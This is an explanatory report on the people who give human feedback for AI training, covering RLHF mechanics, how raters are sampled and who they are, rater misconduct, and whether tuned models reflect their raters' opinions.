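# Representative and self-selected samples of the people who give feedback for AI training

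## What is human feedback, and what would make its givers representative?

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gets most of its abilities from a first stage of training in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After this stage, it tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful ones, so developers train it further. One of their main tools is human feedback, which consists of people's recorded judgements of a model's answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, called preference data, and use them to derive a training signal that pushes the model toward the kind of answer people picked.

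The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still considers the dominant one. It relies on people choosing between answers rather than on experts writing ideal ones. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The raters, meaning anyone whose judgement goes into the data, are few compared with the public that reads the results. Most are paid workers, and some are users who happened to click a button. Whether that matters depends on how their choices are used.

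### From a question to a retrained model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" as an example of a request to which reasonable people want different replies. Some want a reply that affirms their religious faith, and others want a secular reply, for example that healing takes time. Below, A is the faith-based reply and B is the secular one.

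The developer first gives the prompt to one or more models and collects two or more replies, seldom more than four. The replies differ because the model picks its words with some randomness. This step limits which preferences the raters can express. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the model hardly ever writes answer A, the data will contain no comparisons between faith-based and secular replies, so training cannot reflect anyone's preference between them.

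Next, raters compare the candidate answers. Some interfaces ask them to choose one, and others ask how strongly they prefer it. Lambert describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic that used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The researchers reduced these ratings to simple choices before training on them. Lambert adds that the chosen answer may still be poor, because raters only judged it better than the alternatives shown.

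In the third step the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will rate highly. Usually this is a language model whose final layer the developer has swapped for one that outputs a single number, the answer's score. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

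Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The formula has no term for the rater. It implicitly assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). When a believer picks A and an atheist picks B, the formula treats the disagreement as chance, much as if one person had wavered. It also assumes that preferences follow a consistent order, which people's preferences don't always do. A grieving person might prefer a warm reply to a brief one, a brief one to a practical one, and a practical one to the warm one, because a different quality stood out each time.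 Some researchers add a number for each rater's reliability, which lets raters differ in how closely they follow the shared ranking but still assumes there is only one.

The mix of raters can change which answer scores higher, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that religious raters choose the faith-based answer, A, 90% of the time and other raters choose it 20% of the time. If religious people make up a share s of the raters, A wins a fraction 0.2 + 0.7s of all comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls this average the pooled win probability, and the developer fits the gap between the two answers' scores to it. With s at 70%, A wins 69% of comparisons and scores 0.80 points higher than the other answer. With s at 30%, A wins 41% and scores 0.36 points lower. The order flips when s passes 43%, even though each rater's preferences stay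 the same.

Real reward models are more complicated than this arithmetic. They learn from many prompts at once, often with a single rater's verdict on each, so the influence of the mix of raters spreads across prompts. The basic point still holds, though. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many people's comparisons produces a score that depends partly on how the developer sampled those people, not a neutral "human preference". The developer also cannot easily detect the problem afterwards. If A wins 69% of comparisons, perhaps everybody leans mildly toward A, or perhaps two camps hold firm and opposite views. Qin and colleagues proved more generally that when raters differ, choices between pairs of answers are not enough to work out the underlying spread of preferences, and that rankings of three or more are needed (restated in *From RLHF to Direct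 Alignment*, 2026).

In the fourth step the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model may find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, so the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting from the earlier version, with a strength usually written τ. Liu and colleagues give the ideal result in closed form: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ). In the example, a lead of 0.80 with τ = 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.2. A smaller τ tilts the odds much further toward A, which matters to the people who preferred B.

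Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so it depends in the same way on who makes the comparisons. Developers also use AI models instead of human raters for part of the work. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models is not public.

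### Ways of choosing the raters

A sample can only be representative of a particular group, which survey researchers call the target population. Careful researchers define it exactly. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) defines the target population of an August 2026 survey as people aged 18 and over living in the United States outside institutions such as prisons. For feedback, the target population might be the adult users of one chatbot or, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the populations of five countries.

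In a probability sample, every member of the target population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pew, a polling organisation, comes close to this by mailing invitations to randomly chosen households from the US Postal Service's address list and asking the adult with the next birthday to take part. A feedback study could recruit people the same way and then ask them to compare chatbot answers.

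To build a quota sample, an organiser picks from available volunteers until the shares of age, gender and similar traits match a census. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) did this for Britain and the United States in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, matched them to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, and asked them to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. The samples still differed somewhat from recent census data, and the researchers could only partly correct this.

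A self-selected sample consists of whoever chose to take part. Examples are the people who click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer, and the visitors who compare the answers of different models on Arena, a public website.

Both kinds of sample involve self-selection, so they don't divide neatly into good and bad. Prolific workers chose to join the site, and then chose the study. In *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024), a pair of essays for a US government agency, Brick points out that quotas on such opt-in panels fix the proportions of the people selected but cannot remove the self-selection in the pool they come from. For Pew's probability sample, 12% of those approached responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of the respondents invited to join the panel agreed, 40% of those were still active when the August 2026 survey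 began, and 92% of the panelists sampled for it took part. Multiplied together, these give a response rate of 3%. Bailey prefers to call such surveys "random contact" rather than random samples, since the researcher controls whom to approach but the people approached decide whether to answer.

Contacting people at random still seems to make samples more accurate. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six samples of about 5,000 US adults each, all given the same questionnaire in the summer of 2021. Three came from probability-based panels and three from opt-in sources that used quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and education. All six went through the same weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample's make-up matches the population's. Against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data, the probability-based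 panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

Some of that gap has little to do with who signs up. Pew traced much of the opt-in error to people who answered "yes" to almost everything, apparently without reading. The probability-based panels were less accurate than the opt-in samples on turnout in the 2020 election. They overstated it by 8 or 9 points, presumably because politically engaged people are more willing to join, while the opt-in samples came within 3. Nobody in this study judged a chatbot's replies, so the size of the error could be quite different for AI feedback.

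### Representative of whom, and on what

Raters, the users of a product, and the people affected by its use are easy to confuse. For example, a chatbot might help landlords write to their tenants. A paid worker judges drafts of a letter, a landlord sends one, and a tenant who may never have opened the chatbot has to deal with it. Raters who matched the landlords perfectly would still not represent the tenants. Kirk and colleagues built this distinction into an experiment in which one group of participants picks a favourite model and the researchers measure how well it suits other groups, who had no part in the choice.

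After choosing a population, researchers must choose which characteristics the sample should match. Zhang and colleagues' samples, recruited by the polling company YouGov, matched their countries on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. They were not matched on religion, which could be the most important characteristic for the prompt about loss. A sample with exactly the right ages and regions might still contain too many or too few believers. Weighting and quotas both rely on the assumption that, within each matched group, the people who take part think like those who do not.

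Coyne calls a pool of raters diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, and representative if its membership roughly matches the make-up of the population. PRISM, with 1,500 people born in 75 countries, is diverse by the standards of the field but does not represent the world's population. *PLURAL* (2026), a later multi-country dataset, counts nine PRISM respondents from India and one from Brazil, whereas 1,500 people drawn in proportion to world population would include around 260 Indians. Kirk and colleagues use the term "census-representative" only for their British and American samples, and they describe the dataset as a whole as skewed toward White, Western and educated people who speak English.

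A sample can also have the right proportions but too few people from small groups to be useful. A group that makes up 1% of a country supplies about three people to a representative sample of 300, the minimum size for PRISM's two national samples, and three people are too few to represent a whole community's views. Pew handles this by recruiting extra members of a small group and then weighting them back down to their true share, as it did with Asian Americans in the August 2026 survey. A developer could do the same with raters by giving less weight to each comparison from the enlarged group. Even so, estimates for small groups can remain imprecise. Results for the 252 respondents in that survey who were born in 2001 or later have a margin of error of 7.5 points, compared with 1.6 for the full sample.

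Only evidence can show whether the make-up of the raters changes the model, and whether correcting that make-up helps. In the worked example the make-up must change the model, because the share of religious raters determines the scores. In real training the effect could be small if nearly everybody agrees on most prompts or if the candidate answers hardly differ. A correction might also fail to help. A developer might match a census on age and gender but miss the trait that divides people, or might recruit the right people but lose their disagreement when combining their choices into a single score.

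## Who gives the feedback that trains AI models?

Developers get feedback from contractors hired through agencies, crowdworkers paid by the task, volunteers, their own users, and AI models, which do part of the rating. The best-documented pools of raters date from 2020 to 2023, when developers still described them in research papers. Most of what outsiders know about the pools of 2026 comes from journalists, a trade union and the raters themselves.

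### Contractors

The most detailed early account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that came shortly before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. To screen candidates, the researchers asked them to mark which texts in a set were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and to rank several model answers to the same prompt. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with their own labels and rankings. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could cover many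 groups, but for legal reasons it could not choose contractors by demographic traits, so it relied on these self-assessments.

The cutoffs were 75% agreement on each of the two shared tasks and a grade of 6 for the written answers. The researchers applied them loosely and used their own judgement to make the final choice. A rule like this removes careless people, but it also removes careful people who disagree with the researchers about what is offensive or which answer is better, and agreement rates alone don't show which people are careless.

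The researchers then sent the contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people answered, fewer than half. Fourteen of them were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree. Based on the reported percentages, four were Filipino, four were Bangladeshi, three were American, and seven other countries had one person each. The list of ethnicities has no entry for South Asians, which probably explains why ten people are listed as Southeast Asian. With only 19 respondents, each person accounts for about five percentage points, and the results leave out the twenty or so contractors who did not reply.

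Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the 40 people they had hired. They hired a second group from the same vendors, who skipped the screening and produced no training data. This group also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3. In another test, they split the raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in its training groups and 69.6% of those made by new raters, so it had not simply learned the quirks of particular raters. But both groups of hires came through the same two companies, so we can't tell from these tests how people whom neither company would recruit might have chosen.

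Screening doesn't seem to have made the contractors more likely to agree with each other. The screened contractors agreed about 73% of the time and the unscreened ones about 77%. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so for most prompts they could not tell whether contractors would have disagreed.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning their model to the contractors' preferences and also "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", since they wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor who followed the instructions could therefore prefer one answer in training and another in evaluation. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's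 customers, who had joined through a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their method can align a model to a specific group of people, and did not claim that they had found the right group.

For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for making models safer, researchers used 70 full-time crowdworkers managed by a company called AIJet. At first the agreement rate was only 60% to 70%. Raters and researchers differed over whether a wrong answer counts as harmful, and over how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalisation. The researchers attributed the disagreement to their own criteria, which they thought were too simple, and discussed the raters' questions with AIJet almost daily. Over two months agreement rose to around 90%, the level the researchers required before accepting a batch of work. Clearer criteria must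 account for some of that rise. Some of it could also come from raters learning which view of gun control the researchers expected, and the agreement rate would look the same in either case.

### Crowdworkers

Anthropic recruited most of its early raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people pick small tasks from a list and earn a fixed sum for each. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues invited US workers who held the site's "Masters" qualification. They also tried workers from other countries, but judged their work to be worse based on spot checks, not a systematic study. They guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations would also judge answers well, so they assessed workers' writing and did not filter anyone on agreement. The raters mostly applied their own ideas of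 "helpful" and "harmful", although the researchers told them that lying isn't helpful.

When Bai and colleagues later measured agreement, the raters had made the same choice as the researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They called this poor, but the training still worked. They also found that raters who often brought up difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between two answers is harder on those topics. This is a reason to distrust agreement as a measure of quality, since a strict cutoff would have excluded some of the raters who asked the hardest questions.

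Choosing people by their writing also affects who remains. Anthropic gave its most important tasks to about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork. In its survey, 18% of the select workers had no college degree, compared with 35% of the wider pool. Only 28 select workers answered, so the difference could be partly chance.

The table compares these two Anthropic pools with OpenAI's contractors and with the raters of Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). All of Sparrow's raters lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language.

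| Raters | Under 35 | 65 or older | White | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI contractors (19 answers) | 74% | 0% | 32% | 44% |
| Anthropic, wider pool (115 answers) | 25% | 2% | 82% | 52% |
| Anthropic, select workers (28 answers) | 46% | 0% | 68% | 46% |
| DeepMind, Sparrow | 48% | 3% | 81% | 54% |

The pools differ a lot in ethnicity, mostly because of where each company recruited. All of them have nearly equal numbers of women and men, and almost no one over 65. In *LaMDA*, a paper about a Google chatbot, Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) also reported an age imbalance, with too many raters aged 25 to 34. They attributed this to how they had recruited, and warned that their raters might not reflect the people who would use the model.

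Tables like this count each person once, even though people who make more comparisons have more influence on training. At one stage of Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. The same pattern appears in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), for which the company paid 324 US crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers. The group looked representative by the usual demographic standard, as 79% of its members were White, compared with 75.8% in the census. But about 50 of them made about 80% of the attacks.

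Survey researchers estimate how much information is lost when some people count for more than others by dividing one by the sum of everybody's squared shares. If 50 people contribute 1.6% of the data each and 250 people contribute 0.08% each, the result is about 77, so for estimating the group's average opinion, these 300 people are worth about 77 who contribute equally. The true figure is probably lower, since the 50 were surely not equally busy. Anthropic's researchers found that the busiest workers had not distorted the study's main results, but those results were about how easily people could provoke different models, not people's opinions.

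Pay on these projects was modest. For the provocation study, Anthropic paid MTurk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. It expected them to finish at least two sets an hour, which would earn them at least $15 to $19. It paid Upwork contractors $20 an hour. MTurk's payment by the task also affects who supplies the data. Bai and colleagues noticed that it encouraged quicker conversations, and that MTurk workers took on more work than the hourly contractors, producing at least 80% of the select group's comparisons in a typical week.

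Many researchers who use crowdworkers don't ask who they are. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) reports in its appendix that the researchers collected no demographic data on their raters. It instead gives figures from a 2018 study of MTurk as a whole, which found that 75% of workers were in the US and 16% in India. Those figures describe the workers available seven years earlier, and the people who took the task may have been quite different.

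### Volunteers and open voting

In OpenAssistant, a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, volunteers wrote the questions and answers and ranked the answers. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, counted over 13,500 contributors, who produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and 461,000 quality ratings. Anybody could join, and contributors earned points and leaderboard places instead of money. Much of an answer's score depended on other people later ranking it highly, and contributors could lose points if others voted their answers down. This probably discouraged spam, but it also gave people a reason to write what the community already liked.

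Publicity determined who contributed to the project. English dominated the data because the project grew out of the English-speaking open-source AI community. Spanish came second because well-known figures in Spanish machine learning had promoted the project. As with Anthropic's crowdworkers, a few very active people supplied much of the data, and Kilcher and colleagues warned users of the dataset to expect bias as a result.

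They also surveyed contributors through the project's channel on Discord, a chat service, and 270 people, or 2% of the contributors, responded. The respondents were largely male but varied in education, experience with AI and reasons for taking part. People who follow a project's chat channel are likely to be its keenest members, so the other 98% may have been different. The survey has the same weakness as the data it describes, since both come from people who chose to take part.

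The people who vote on Arena, the model-comparison site, are harder to describe. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site then reveals the models' names. The site began as a research project called Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. Its founders use the votes to rank models and have also released batches of votes, which developers can train on. In 2024 they wrote that they expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, and acknowledged that this could bias the results. They did not base this expectation on a survey. A visitor's language is clear from the question, but the vote doesn't record age, education, occupation or whether the voter has a stake in a particular model. An open site cannot easily keep out people with such a stake.

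### Users, and the contractors who read their chats

Some users give feedback by pressing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers don't publish a profile of these users. Many more contribute only their conversations, and developers pay other people to rate the replies.

OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, according to a September 2026 report by the technology news site 404 Media. For the report, *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) saw internal documents and talked to a person who works on the prompts. By this account, a contractor first reads the user's message, sometimes with a summary of what that user has asked before and where they may live. The contractor then writes down what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several candidate answers. OpenAI's guides ask for replies that are "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and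 contractors mark down flattery and replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as a person.

In this arrangement, the contractor's own taste matters less than it might seem, because the contractor guesses what the user wanted and applies a standard that OpenAI wrote. The user has no say in which reply is preferred. Ouyang and colleagues noted in their work on InstructGPT that contractors who saw only the prompt could misread what the user wanted.

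Users' privacy settings determine whose conversations reach the contractors. ChatGPT's consumer plans allow training on chats unless the user switches this off, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Anthropic also has people review real chats, but only those of users who have the "Help improve our AI models" setting turned on, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian summary of Cox's report. Both samples leave out the people who care most about privacy, who may well ask different questions from everyone else.

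The Insider also reports that the contractors work through Mercor, a company that supplies people to train AI, and that Mercor finds them through a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles. It adds that one rater in North America earned over $50 an hour.

### From cheap raters to experts

Mercor is part of a wider change in who does this work. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that the company hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. It looks for astronomers, lawyers, investment bankers and comedians, among others. A dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour and a poet up to $150. A video editor whom Mint interviewed applied for a job that paid up to $45 an hour. An AI system interviews the applicants. Contractors can earn $250 for bringing in someone else, and these referrals probably make the pool more uniform, since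 people mostly know others with similar jobs and backgrounds.

Developers hire experts because, as models improve, the general public can't tell whether a legal argument or a diagnosis is correct. But experts are even less like the general public than crowdworkers are. Many also take the work because they need a job, such as the white-collar workers in Mint's reporting who had lost theirs or sent out hundreds of applications. A lawyer's training helps much less with deciding whether a grieving person should get a religious reply than with answering a question about contract law.

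Lower-paid raters still do some of this work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance through their employer. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% got paid for such time.

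Some of the union's findings concern the quality of the ratings. In its survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks without enough training. Among those whose employer set an estimated time per task, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey covered data work broadly, including people who rate Google's search results, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to answer a union's questions, so the survey is weak evidence of the average rater's income. It does suggest that the pool contains many people who can accept irregular hours at low pay, and a developer who advertises such jobs will not get a cross-section of the country.

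### Raters who use AI

Some people hired for their judgement pass the work to a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. The rules forbid using AI. Two of the three said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using it, and one of those two said this happened constantly. A former contractor admitted to using AI. Mercor said that it removes anyone it catches, and had earlier told Mint that it had caught some people.

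Raters who use AI to do their work are difficult to catch. OpenAI's contractors check one another's work, and their reviewer guide tells them not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, heavy use of the em dash, or work that comes back too fast. Raters who carefully edit the AI's output would go unnoticed. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the ratings comes from chatbots, and the companies may not know either.

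A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. A simple calculation mostly supports them, and suggests that chatbot use is a more serious problem. In the earlier example of a faith-based and a secular reply to a grieving person, if half the raters are religious, the faith-based reply might win 55% of comparisons. If one rater in ten chooses at random, its share falls to 54.5%, and if one in ten deliberately picks the reply they like less, it falls to 54%, so it still wins in both cases. But if one in ten asks a chatbot that always prefers the secular reply, the faith-based reply wins only 49.5% and comes second.

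These numbers are invented, and a real chatbot would be less consistent. Random errors mostly cancel out across raters, but a chatbot's leanings don't, because everyone who consults it gets much the same opinion. Even if a developer recruited raters who matched a census exactly, their feedback could still repeat one chatbot's preference many times.

### AI models as official raters

Developers also use AI feedback openly, since it is faster and far cheaper than paying people. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developer writes a short list of principles, and a language model judges which of two answers to a prompt better fits one of them. These judgements replace human comparisons in training the reward model. In the original version, people still judged which answers were more helpful, and the AI judged only which were less harmful.

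AI can also make a small amount of human feedback more useful for training. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, people give a conversation one overall rating, and a language model estimates how much each part contributed to that rating.

Written principles move the decision from the raters to the people who write the principles. In the example of the grieving person, an AI judge that applies the principle "choose the reply that assumes nothing about the reader's religion" will pick the secular reply almost every time, regardless of how many people in the population are religious. A principle such as "choose the reply that would comfort this person most" doesn't specify whether the reply should be religious, so the judge will decide based on what it learned in its own training, including from earlier raters' feedback. The raters therefore still have some influence, but it becomes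 very hard to trace.

A good argument for having a model give feedback based on published principles is that anyone can read the principles and object to them, while hardly anyone can inspect the opinions of several thousand contractors. The change is also smaller than it looks, because human raters work from the developer's instructions too, as OpenAI's did in 2022. The main difference is that a human rater can read an instruction in an unexpected way, or bring up a case that its writers never considered. Bai and colleagues wanted this variety when they let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant.

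### What developers do not disclose

Some early researchers reported information about their raters as part of their results. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an OpenAI project, argued that a model's raters should include members of the groups it affects. For transparency, the researchers published a survey of their own raters, who were more likely to be White and American.

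No large developer is known to have published such a survey of the raters for a current model. The public doesn't know how many people rate answers for each model, which countries they live in, how the company selects them, or how much of the data the busiest raters produce. Developers also don't disclose what happens when raters disagree, how much weight users' clicks get, or, as Lambert observed, how they divide the work between people and AI. According to The Insider, the internal documents on Project Lily don't name the model the contractors were helping to train.

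Secrecy keeps outsiders from filling these gaps. Cox's sources stayed anonymous because their employers don't allow them to talk to the press, and Communications Workers of America says that non-disclosure agreements stop workers from describing their jobs. Even Anthropic's 2022 raters, whose demographics the company published, had instructions stating that the project was confidential. The use of outside vendors such as Mercor also makes information harder to get, because the vendors hire the contractors and hold the records about them.

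## Do trained models take on the opinions of their raters?

Developers say little about who rates their models' answers, but outsiders can ask a finished model questions and see whose answers it resembles. If a model answers more like graduates than like people who left school at 16, graduates may have had more influence on its training. Researchers have found many such resemblances since 2023, but showing that the raters caused them is much harder. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that raters affect a model's opinions less than the early results implied, at least with the preference data that developers ordinarily use.

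### An opinion poll for language models

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test made up of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 of Pew's American Trends Panel surveys, together with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the US. The questions cover topics from guns to personal relationships. The researchers put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Much newer models have replaced all nine, so the scores are out of date, but other researchers still use the questions and the method.

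For each question, the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to A, B, C and so on as its next word, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. They then compared this spread of answers with the spread within each group.

Their measure takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" should count as closer than one that answers "not at all". They therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of steps that people would have to move along the scale to turn one spread of answers into the other. With N options the longest possible distance is N − 1, and the score for one question is

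alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 the worst possible one. The researchers averaged the scores over all the questions.

Suppose a question about how much easy access to guns contributes to violence has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". In a hypothetical group, 40% choose the first option, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the last. A model puts all its probability on "a great deal". To match the model, 30% of the group would have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, which makes 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1 step per person. The longest possible distance is 3 steps, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A second model that spreads its probability evenly over the four options is only half a step per person away and scores 0.83, even though its answer doesn't depend on the question.

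Santurkar and colleagues compared base models, which had only learned to predict text, with models that developers had also tuned on human feedback. The table gives the scores of four OpenAI models for five groups. The two models whose names begin with "text" are the tuned ones.

| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
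| ada | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| text-ada-001 | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.696 | 0.709 | 0.698 |
| davinci | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |

The base model ada matched the opinions of very conservative people (0.811) slightly better than those of liberals (0.798), while text-davinci-003 matched liberals (0.721) clearly better than very conservative people (0.661). But ada is much smaller than text-davinci-003, so the base model davinci is a fairer comparison. OpenAI kept text-davinci-003's training data private, so it may differ from davinci in more than the feedback.

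From davinci to text-davinci-003, the score for very conservative people fell by 0.111 and the score for liberals by 0.053. The tuned model moved away from every group, including liberals, but about twice as far from the very conservative as from liberals. In the smaller pair of models, tuning lowered all the scores and hardly changed the order of the groups.

The scores fell partly because text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people who share a political label still disagree with one another. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. When the researchers adjusted each group's answers to concentrate on the group's most common one, the model's answers came close to those of liberals and moderates. They described this as almost a caricature of those groups. On religion, however, its answers were closer to those of conservatives.

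All nine models, including the base models, poorly matched the opinions of some groups, among them people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT contractors found nobody over 65, which could help explain the poor match with older people, but feedback can't be the whole reason because the base models had the same weakness without it. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved its score for that group, but the gaps between groups remained.

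Santurkar and colleagues warned developers against treating the score as a target. A model that matched the public perfectly would repeat the public's prejudices, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They meant the score as a way to notice when a model misrepresents a group.

### Opinions in the reward model

If raters' opinions reach a model through RLHF, they should show up first in the reward model. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven openly available reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions. Each reward model scored the possible answers to a question separately, and Elle turned the scores into probabilities. Elle then ranked the demographic groups by how well each reward model matched them.

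The rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The reward models' rankings were most alike for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.8), and much less alike for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.3). On average, the models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, which is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models.

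This similarity counts somewhat against the idea that raters determine a model's opinions. Three of the seven reward models came from OpenAssistant, whose raters were volunteers, while at least two others learned from feedback from AI models. If the raters' views mattered most, the rankings should have differed more. However, Elle did not test the models before they received feedback, and the results date mostly from 2024, so something else these models share could explain the similarity.

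Leaving groups out of the rater pool can also make a reward model less accurate, whatever its opinions. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Rule-based software rewrote 1,843 prompts in AAL, along with a better and a worse answer to each. The models then picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but gave a higher score to a reply that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

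The researchers found little African American Language (AAL) in the preference data used to train these reward models and suggested that this partly explained the low scores for AAL. The rewriting could also have contributed, because software that rewrites text by rules can produce odd sentences, and a reward model might give any odd text a low score. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no clear difference. Most of those texts were social media posts with no prompt, so they were not a good test either. Researchers would have to ask AAL speakers to learn what they would prefer a chatbot to write.

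### Before and after feedback

Comparing a model before and after tuning is more informative than testing only the final version. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, which had been through only the first stage of training, and the version Meta had tuned. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model called abortion a complex topic and listed arguments for and against. Overall, the base model took sides, though not always the same one, and the tuned model mostly did not.

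Tam also measured the model's internal activity along a direction that separates the tweets of Republican members of Congress from those of Democrats. Across the 84 prompts, the spread of this measure shrank from 1.75 in the base model to 0.40 in the tuned one. The direction remained, however, and researchers can still push the model along it to produce partisan text.

Tam thinks the left-leaning results of other studies may come from the question format, because a model that has to agree or disagree with a statement can't reply that there are good arguments on both sides. This is a good reason to be careful with political quizzes, but the lean also appears in role-play. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play over several turns, and seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, which was not significantly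 different from zero. Role-play may also push a model to take a side, so current models may lean left when they have to choose and list arguments when they don't.

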